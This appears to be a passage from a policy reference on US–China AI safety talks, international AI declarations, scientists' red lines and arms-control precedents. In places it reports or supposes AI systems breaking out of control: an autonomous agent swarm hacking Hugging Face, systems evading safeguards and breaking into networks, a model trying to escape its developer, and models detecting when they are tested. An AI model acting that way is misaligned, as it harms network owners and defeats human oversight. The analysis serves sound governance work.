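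The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement on it as light on details. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though an incident with a military AI system could fall under both.

At a press briefing in Beijing on 28 September, a foreign reporter said that China had favoured a broad approach that included ethical guidelines, whereas the new channel looked more like the narrow American approach, and asked whether China was changing its position. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly, but repeated that the United Nations should be the main venue for governing AI and added that China was also willing to talk to the United States (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). China seems to have accepted the narrow channel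 as an addition to its broader programme rather than a replacement for it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during a regional economic summit in Shenzhen. Public accounts of what they agreed on AI conflict.

The fullest official account of the meeting between Xi and Trump comes from China's Xinhua, in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump lists "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. The only new joint commitment is to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and Xinhua doesn't say whether the plan will cover AI.

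Other claims come from American officials and the press. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes him as rejecting global rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails but does not list any. It also reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

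| Point | Where it comes from | In China's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press report | No |
| No global rules on AI | Trump's position, in press reports | No |
| AI always under human control | Xi's remarks | Yes, as Xi's view |
| Closer cooperation on AI | Remarks by both leaders | Yes, but not as a joint commitment |

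China's account doesn't present any of these points as agreed, so none of them is a commitment that both governments have confirmed. This doesn't prove Bessent wrong, since governments leave things out of such accounts, and this one also omits Trump's objection to regulation. But Beijing did report the agreement on nuclear weapons in 2024, so its failure to report an agreement this time is a reason for caution.

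If Bessent's report is accurate, the new agreement is broader but weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. It covers every military decision that uses AI, not only the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it requires humans to be "involved", while the 2024 statement requires human control. For example, an officer who spends a few seconds approving a target chosen by a computer is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

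There is no clear public evidence that the November round of the dialogue took place. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention it, and if officials met separately before the end of the month, neither government seems to have publicised it. The presidents did discuss AI on 19 November, which might satisfy Washington's wording. That conversation would be a poor substitute for a working session, because leaders who are also discussing tariffs and Taiwan have little time for details such as how to define an AI incident.

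### How would a warning work?

Neither government appears to have published rules for the incident channel. In September, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

An example shows how much remains to be settled. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Suppose a similar swarm, which nobody ordered to attack, enters the network of a Chinese power company. A useful warning would need four steps:

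1. The developer notices and tells Washington. No comprehensive federal law requires this, and reports under California's SB 53 go to a state office.
2. An American official decides that the event is serious enough. Bessent's phrase was a threat to national security, but the September texts contain no threshold at all.
3. The official reaches someone in Beijing who can act. Bessent and He negotiated the channel, but a treasury is not the obvious place to handle a cyberattack at night. The National Security Council and China's Foreign Ministry are other candidates, as are the armed forces.
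4. The recipient believes the warning and responds. The texts don't oblige the recipient to reply or to hold back from retaliating, and they don't oblige the sender to help stop the swarm.

The third step has failed before. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel would need officials with orders to answer even when their government is angry, because a lack of phone lines was not the main problem in either case.

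Agents can also move through a network in minutes, while a government may need hours to establish what happened and agree on what to tell a rival. An early warning would therefore have to be short and uncertain. The United States might say only that an American system is out of control, that nobody ordered the attack, and how to recognise its traffic. Even this information could reveal how the agents got in.

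The incentive to warn also depends on the kind of incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning does the sender 5 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that mistaken retaliation would do it 200. Considering only these two harms, the warning is worth sending if it lowers the chance of retaliation by more than 5 ÷ 200 = 2.5 percentage points. A swarm loose in a foreign power grid probably meets that condition. A model that tries to escape its developer's control but never leaves the laboratory does not, because it has given no other country a reason to retaliate. Yet the attempted escape might teach the other government more about how to prevent a disaster.

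Under these incentives, the channel would be better at preventing misunderstandings than accidents. To learn about each other's near misses, the governments would need a separate duty to report them, with some protection for the secrets involved.

### Was the political content of models on the agenda?

Neither the official passages on AI nor the reports of the three topics for May mention what models may say about politics. The leaders did discuss political differences, including Taiwan in both September and November, but the public accounts concern American policy towards the island, not what a chatbot should say about it. The two governments have so far kept value specifications out of their talks on AI safety, which is the best diplomatic evidence that this is possible.

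The separation may not last once officials start defining terms. In Shenzhen, Xi referred to AI safety risks using the word *anquan*, which in Chinese policy can include threats to political and social order. China Economic Net's commentary on the new dialogue, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), lists the spread of false information first among AI risks, followed by privacy leaks, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse. The topics it names for the dialogue itself are the limits of AI's use, the safety and controllability of systems, malicious risks and sudden dangers. These are closer to the American list, but "malicious risks" could still cover false information.

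The phrase "misuse and abuse" has the same weakness. If American users spread AI-generated rumours about a Chinese leader, Beijing could call that an AI incident and ask Washington to stop it. Washington would almost certainly refuse, and each side might then take the other's warnings less seriously. The governments could avoid this by limiting the channel to a list of physical and technical events, such as an AI system attacking critical infrastructure or evading its operator's control.

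### Hopeful and sceptical readings

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He argued that it requires only that each side recognise that both are vulnerable, not that they trust each other. In his view it would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. One reason for having such a channel, according to his colleagues at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, is that powers that already distrust each other could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation.

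The case for a channel is strong, but it is weaker for this one because nobody has announced the parts on Sun's list. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the September emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last beyond the two presidents' personal relationship. That would matter a great deal if the contacts took place regularly, but the official AI talks under Biden lapsed after a single meeting. The first test for the new talks was the November round.

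Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that the two countries could easily set up a notification system but doubts that they will use it effectively. He points out that the plan doesn't involve private companies, and he expects little change in the competition between the countries. Leaving out companies is the more serious problem, because a developer will often be the first to know that its own system has gone wrong. Continued competition is less of an objection, since a warning system can prevent a war between rivals even if they compete as much as before.

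The hopeful expert comment comes largely from Chinese institutions, whose government wants to present the relationship as stable. American officials also have reasons to advertise success after a summit. The governments' next actions will be better evidence than either side's comments. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. The governments would go beyond what they had confirmed by 5 December if they did any of the following: name contacts for the channel, list the incidents that would trigger it, or both publish the same sentence on military decisions.

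## What have wider international forums agreed?

The United States and China have confirmed little in writing to each other, but both signed wider declarations on AI at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in New Delhi in 2026. Between those two meetings, each country declined to sign a statement that the other accepted, first China and then the United States. None of these texts is legally binding.

### Four summits

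Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but the declaration did not require anyone to test or withhold a model.

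In a statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two severe dangers: models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. They also planned to work with companies on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed its statement, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The statement praised the Bletchley summit, but the New Zealand computer scientist Ali Knott found that the statement itself contained nothing concrete about risks (Knott, *Paris AI Summit summary*). RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from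 a British defence think tank, reports that organisations had to use nearby hotels to present their work on security threats. Speakers told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit agreement for different reasons. Britain wanted more practical detail on global governance and national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

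More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. It described secure and trustworthy AI as a basis for economic benefits and listed voluntary projects, but set no limits on dangerous models.

| Summit | Signatories | Treatment of catastrophic risk | Leading AI powers that did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Recognised as possible; joint study promised | None |
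| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Specific dangers named; thresholds planned | China |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries | Nothing concrete | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries | General support for secure AI | None |

### The network of institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, but later formed an association of its own institutions to represent it abroad.

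The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The new name describes a narrower job. Members can agree on how to measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack without agreeing on how much help is too much, so the change probably made it easier for the United States to stay. But the network's work can't by itself establish when a developer should stop.

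### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The UN has the widest membership of these forums. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise evidence about non-military AI without prescribing policies. The Assembly approved their appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Every member state can take part in the Dialogue, which has no power to make rules.

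The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented a preliminary report there, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, listed safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as the priorities.

China supports a central role for the UN, but in July 2025 it also proposed its own body, a World AI Cooperation Organization provisionally based in Shanghai. The organisation would help countries coordinate their development plans, rules and technical standards while fully respecting differences in national policy. This would appeal to governments that want access to AI but dislike the conditions Western countries attach to it. The proposal did not require anyone to test models or report accidents, so it was more a plan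 for an institution than a safety standard.

### The initiatives of autumn 2026

Governments returned to the subject of catastrophic risk in autumn 2026, after AI systems had evaded safeguards and broken into real networks. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The countries included Germany, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list that day.

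The appeal asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to do their work. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also suggests exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

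Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes promises from both companies and governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The list was still changing, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one company, Sakana AI.

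China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

The Paris Call covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Its main commitments are these:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format.
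- Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and install mechanisms to shut down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will give whistleblowers secure channels for reporting systemic risks.

The shutdown promise is unusually definite, because a developer either has such a mechanism or doesn't. But the words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models that other people run. The text only acknowledges the danger that people will remove the safeguards from those copies. It also sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

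The published versions differ on verification. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list it among the areas where results are urgently needed, but the Canadian version omits the word. The omission may be a drafting error, but it matters because without verification, countries in any agreement would have to rely on trust.

At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council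 that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks.

His call binds no government, and he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, focused instead on urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI processors. Poorer countries have good reason to ask for this, since a country without computing power or trained evaluators can't check a model for itself.

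A week after the Barbados summit, on 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
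- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, and he called the principles the start of a conversation (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of 5 December the Compact was still a proposal, with no agreed text.

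The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, and it normally works by consensus. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles. Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). This weakens its position, because it will be asking other countries to accept safeguards that it has not yet written into such a law.

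### Agreement among scientists

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 as private meetings of senior researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, participants endorsed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Among other things, a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The statement gave governments specific limits to negotiate over, but it was not binding on them.

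The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supplied much of the evidence on risks at the start of this reference. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The report describes what researchers know and where they disagree, but does not recommend particular policies. Governments can therefore accept its evidence and still draw opposite conclusions about regulation.

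The 2026 Singapore Consensus goes further by setting out which problems researchers should work on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew it up after a meeting in Singapore in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and researchers from a Chinese government institute also took part.

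Some of its priorities would directly help with a shared standard. For biological and chemical weapons, it recommends studies of how much a model improves an attacker's abilities, and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. For loss of control, it proposes clear red lines and tests that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested. It also recommends that developers retrain open-weight models for harmful purposes before release, to see what others could do with them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

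The Singapore Consensus also explains that rivals can cooperate in this way because research on managing risks often benefits every party with little loss of competitive advantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. That argument is persuasive for a method of filtering pathogen data, but less so for tests of cyberattack skills, which could show a rival how to build a better weapon. The contributors call their text a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and it does not commit their employers to anything.

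*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) is closer to diplomacy. It is a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organisation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group of mostly Chinese companies and institutions, with some academics from Britain, Germany, Russia and elsewhere. The group finished the report in November 2025 and posted it more widely a year later. The report proposes a global system centred on the UN and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. That criticism matches the Chinese government's position, and the US government would not accept it as a neutral premise.

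The agreement among scientists is real, but the three texts have overlapping leadership. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped to lead the Dialogues and sit on the Singapore steering committee, and Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same view reached by three separate groups. Researchers who doubt that catastrophic risks are serious are also less likely to attend such meetings.

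Scientists and former politicians have tried to turn this agreement into a political demand. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to set international limits on unacceptable risks. More than 300 prominent people supported it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, who no longer hold office and so would not have to carry it out.

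### How the texts treat values

Most of these texts avoid saying whose values a model should follow, but they do so in different ways.

| Text | What it says about values |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Supports human rights; allows risk categories to vary with national circumstances and law |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | Promotes democratic values, the rule of law and human rights |
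| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Mentions human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | Respects differences in national policy |
| September 2026 appeal | AI must comply with international law |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nothing specific |
| Manchester Compact, as proposed | Nothing specific in the four guardrails |

General appeals to human rights have not settled much. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* quotes the 2025 Paris statement as endorsing "human rights-based" AI, and China, which requires chatbots to uphold core socialist values, signed it. AI for Less Suffering quotes the same statement as favouring open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", which a government could read as permission to keep its own content rules. A smaller group of leaders in Seoul, which did not include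 China, used the phrase "democratic values", though "democracy" is also one of China's twelve official values.

The Paris Call of 2026 names the harms directly, which shows that a safety text can do without such language. But one clause could still reintroduce politics. It commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". If China joined, its testing standard for chatbots might qualify, and a promise about catastrophic risk would then also cover political censorship. Limiting the clause to the dangers listed elsewhere in the Paris Call would avoid this.

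The same difficulty is more obvious in the World Internet Conference report. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh present China's Interim Measures, which contain the rule on socialist values, as an example of how countries reduce AI risks, and do not separate the political requirements from the technical ones there.

UN negotiations could also blur the line. In his speech to the Security Council, Guterres named AI-driven falsehoods as one of three particular risks to peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He worried that people who can't agree on what is real can't make peace. That concern is reasonable, but a framework that covered falsehoods would have to specify who decides what is false, the question that divided negotiators over cybercrime.

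The British guardrails are worded neutrally, but when Burnham announced them he also said that AI's future should be shaped by "elected governments serving the public". Beijing would find it hard to endorse that phrase if it appeared in the final text. The text would also need to define "bad actors", since some governments would apply the term to their critics.

### Do more members mean emptier wording?

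The effect of adding a party to a forum depends on which clauses that party rejects. Ten countries with no frontier developers might remove nothing on testing, while one company that builds frontier models might remove a great deal. Critics often say that broad forums can agree only on platitudes, following the logic of the overlap test. If every party has a veto, the text can contain only clauses that all of them accept, so a new party can shorten the list but not lengthen it. The limit is less strict in practice because parties can also trade, accepting a clause they dislike in return for one they want.

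The summits only loosely support the charge that wider membership makes agreements vaguer. The statements of 2025 and 2026 had more signatories than the Seoul statement and said less about dangerous models. But the Bletchley Declaration recognised the risk of catastrophic harm, and both the United States and China signed it. The hosts also changed the agenda, since France wanted to attract investment and India wanted to spread AI's benefits. A smaller summit with the same agenda might have been just as vague.

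Comparing the September appeal with the Paris Call is a better test, because they appeared within two months of each other and dealt with the same risks.

| Clause | September appeal: 20 countries and the European Commission | Paris Call: at first, six countries and ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation and sufficient access | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
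| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents |

The demand for incident reporting remains, though in softer language, and the Paris Call extends it to early signs of serious harm. The testing clause is much weaker, because a developer could refuse every outside evaluator by saying that none was appropriate, and nobody could easily prove a breach.

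The testing clause was weakened in the text with fewer countries. Five of the six governments on the first Paris list had signed the September appeal, so they had already accepted mandatory testing in principle. The main newcomers were France and the companies that would have to be tested. Without the drafts, it is impossible to say who weakened the clause, but a larger number of countries can't be the reason.

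The signatories of the two texts also take on different burdens. Governments give up little when they call on companies to test their models, whereas a company that promises to do so may have to delay a product. A weaker clause signed by OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore change more than a stronger one that no developer has accepted. The same reasoning helps to explain why reporting fared better. Each party benefits from the others' warnings, and a developer gives up less by sharing an alert after an accident than by letting an outsider delay a release.

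## Are differing values the main obstacle to agreement?

Governments can agree on AI safeguards without first agreeing on values, so leaving values out of international texts on AI safety need not be a serious weakness. Philosophers and legal scholars have explained how people can agree on rules for different reasons, and this has worked well between hostile states in arms control.

### Sharing rules without sharing reasons

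People often support the same law for different reasons. One voter wants to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, another because the species keep an ecosystem stable, and another because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which the parties settle what to do but leave the underlying theory open. Likewise, China and the United States might both want models to refuse help with a pathogen, China to protect social stability and the United States to protect individual lives.

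Sunstein (1995) adds in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people can accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. American laws often require regulators to set "reasonable" or "feasible" limits without specifying them. This works inside a country because an agency or a court eventually decides. Nobody has that authority over both the United States and China, so a phrase such as "where appropriate" in the Paris Call could remain in dispute indefinitely. Sunstein says that when people can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For AI, that would mean negotiating over a named test instead of a promise to develop models responsibly.

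In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) wanted a firmer kind of agreement. He asked how a democracy can remain stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral doctrines. In an overlapping consensus, citizens support the same principles of justice, each on the moral grounds of their own doctrine. A religious citizen may support freedom of conscience because their faith requires toleration, while a liberal may support it because they believe people should direct their own lives.

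Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps only while doing so serves its interests. His example is a treaty between two rival states. To tell the two apart, he asks whether a party that became dominant would still support the arrangement. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test, since both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy.

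The test suggests that some AI safeguards would last longer than others. A dominant China or United States would still want models to refuse to help terrorists make a pathogen, and would still want its own systems to stop when ordered. But it might abandon a limit on cyberattacks once it no longer feared retaliation.

Rawls's theory doesn't transfer neatly to rival states, because he was writing about citizens who already share some democratic ideals. *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy* (McKittrick-Sweitzer, 2019) argues that even his later theory of international justice could decay into a modus vivendi, because it does too little to stop powerful states from imposing unfair terms on weak ones. But Rawls also calls agreement on principles "worthless" unless the parties agree on how to assess the evidence, and that condition applies to any agreement. If American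 and Chinese testers used different methods to decide whether a model gives dangerous help, a shared limit would mean little.

### From courts to AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted scholars who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about much more powerful future systems. Both groups could support limits on military AI, for example. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Both conditions seem to hold between the United States and China, although a government that considers catastrophic risks remote would dispute the urgency.

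They also warn that these agreements are brittle, because nobody has worked out how far the parties actually agree. An early deal can cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is a vague principle that hides the disagreement and changes nothing, so they advise staying close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with specified tests. Their proposal was for scholars, who have little to gain by secretly breaking such an agreement, while states may have a great deal to gain.

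In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue that misunderstandings cause more of the mistrust between East and West than people usually suppose. Western writers often describe China's social credit system as a single score for each citizen, when it is a collection of separate schemes. Chinese observers tend to judge Western attitudes to privacy by the United States and overlook Europe. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

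ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements remain, for instance about the individual and the state, but they expect practical rules to be more robust when several traditions support them. Buddhism and Western philosophy differ on the place of the individual in the universe, yet both can justify human rights. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also discuss the objection that rules with many justifications may have too little content to guide anyone, or be too fragile to last.

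That objection is partly convincing, since appeals to human rights have settled little in the summit texts. Another of their examples, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, is weak because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Better translation would not remove the conflict between Chinese and American rules on historical facts. Their argument is more convincing for narrow rules about dangers that every government fears.

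### Building common values first

Other proposals begin with a shared set of fundamental values. This has an advantage, because AI changes quickly and a rule tied to one test soon becomes outdated. Countries with common values could update the rule more easily and would be less tempted to exploit gaps in its wording.

*Seeking Human Security Consensus*, a January 2026 paper by He, Li and colleagues at Nanjing University in China, partly addresses this question by proposing a unified scale of "value safety" for generative AI. The researchers collected 1,126 incidents from news reports, public databases and other sources, and grouped them into 31 concepts, then 12 categories, and finally three layers. They then gave six well-known models 90 text-based tests, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

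| Layer | What it covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline human safety | Physical harm, child abuse, violence and extremism, cybercrime | 8.10 |
| Universal alignment and integrity | Bias, fraud, false information, copyright, improper behaviour | 7.42 |
| Contextual and pluralistic values | Cultural, historical and religious sensitivities; political bias | 7.62 |

He et al. say that countries need not adopt a single value system. They want dialogue to settle the baseline while leaving room for differences in the contextual layer. Their proposal is therefore more modest than the word "unified" suggests, and closer to an overlapping consensus.

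Even the baseline is less neutral than it looks. It lists "extremism", a term too disputed to be included in the UN cybercrime treaty. It covers the case of a model that explained how to weaponise anthrax, but it has no category for loss of control. The baseline is a scale built from past incidents, and such scales tend to leave out disasters that haven't happened yet.

The contextual layer shows how political a list of "incidents" can be. One entry is a Chinese educational device that generated an article calling Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant", which He and colleagues classify as "improper deconstruction of cultural figures". Another is Gemini's answer about whether Narendra Modi's policies were fascist. An American agency might instead see a refusal to criticise Mao as the fault.

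The scores show how closely models followed criteria the researchers wrote. The researchers report no survey of whether people in different countries accept those criteria, so the scores don't measure consensus either. A safeguard against catastrophe needs only part of the baseline, so waiting for agreement on the rest would delay it for little benefit.

### Arms control between ideological rivals

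The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion, elections and free speech, but still made agreements about the most dangerous weapons.

Early talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear dangers failed because the two governments saw different problems and pursued different aims, according to the Stanley Center (2020). During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. On 12 December the United States proposed a direct line between the capitals, and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. On 20 June they signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step". Neither government had changed its ideology in those eight months, but both had seen how easily a misunderstanding could lead to nuclear war.

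The hotline was easy to agree on because it limited no weapons and neither side could gain by sabotaging a line it might need. It is a good precedent for an AI incident channel, but a weaker one for rules that require states to give something up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more demanding. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept international inspections. In return, the nuclear powers promised to help with civilian technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American troops. They could work together because both wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small.

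Nearly every state joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s despite inspections, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty suited the superpowers because its main restrictions fell on other countries. The United States and China might similarly find it easiest to agree on keeping dangerous models away from everyone else, but other governments would have reason to resent that.

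The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how an agreement can fail. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

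Differing values don't explain the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention well, because it too condemned biological weapons in public. The lack of inspections is a better explanation. The Soviet political system also mattered, because a government that controls the press and punishes whistleblowers can hide a weapons programme more easily. The same concern applies to secret AI development today, and not only in China, because private companies keep secrets too.

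The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, takes a harsher view of such cases, arguing that hostile governments won't limit capabilities they consider essential and that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. The Soviet programme supports the first claim. But rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine. Vaynman, in a book about arms control between adversaries, finds that a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible by creating uncertainty. Deep differences in values usually change too slowly to explain that timing.

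### An illustrative example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how values and detection interact. Two states adopt the same AI safeguard. Each gains 10 units if the other complies. A state that complies loses 4 units, or 4 + v if the safeguard clashes with its political rules. If a state cheats, the other catches it with probability p, and the cheater then loses 6 units.

Suppose the other state complies. The results are then:

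- Comply: 10 − 4 − v
- Cheat: 10 − 6p

The 10 units arrive either way, so they don't affect the choice. Complying is at least as good as cheating when 4 + v ≤ 6p.

| Political cost, v | Each state's result if both comply | Minimum chance of detection, p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3 | None is high enough |

If v is 3, a state loses 7 units by complying but only 6 if it cheats and is caught, so it would cheat even if detection were certain. Yet both states would gain 3 units if both kept the agreement, compared with nothing if neither adopted the safeguard. A clash of values can therefore prevent a deal that would benefit both sides.

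But removing the clash in values is not enough to prevent cheating. With v at 0, a state still cheats if its chance of being caught is only 50%. If a government acts on only half the violations it detects, as the National Institute for Public Policy might expect of Washington, the average penalty falls to 3 and even certain detection would not deter cheating. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, both the chance of detection and the average penalty were low. Rawls likewise advises states to draft a treaty so that neither can gain by violating it.

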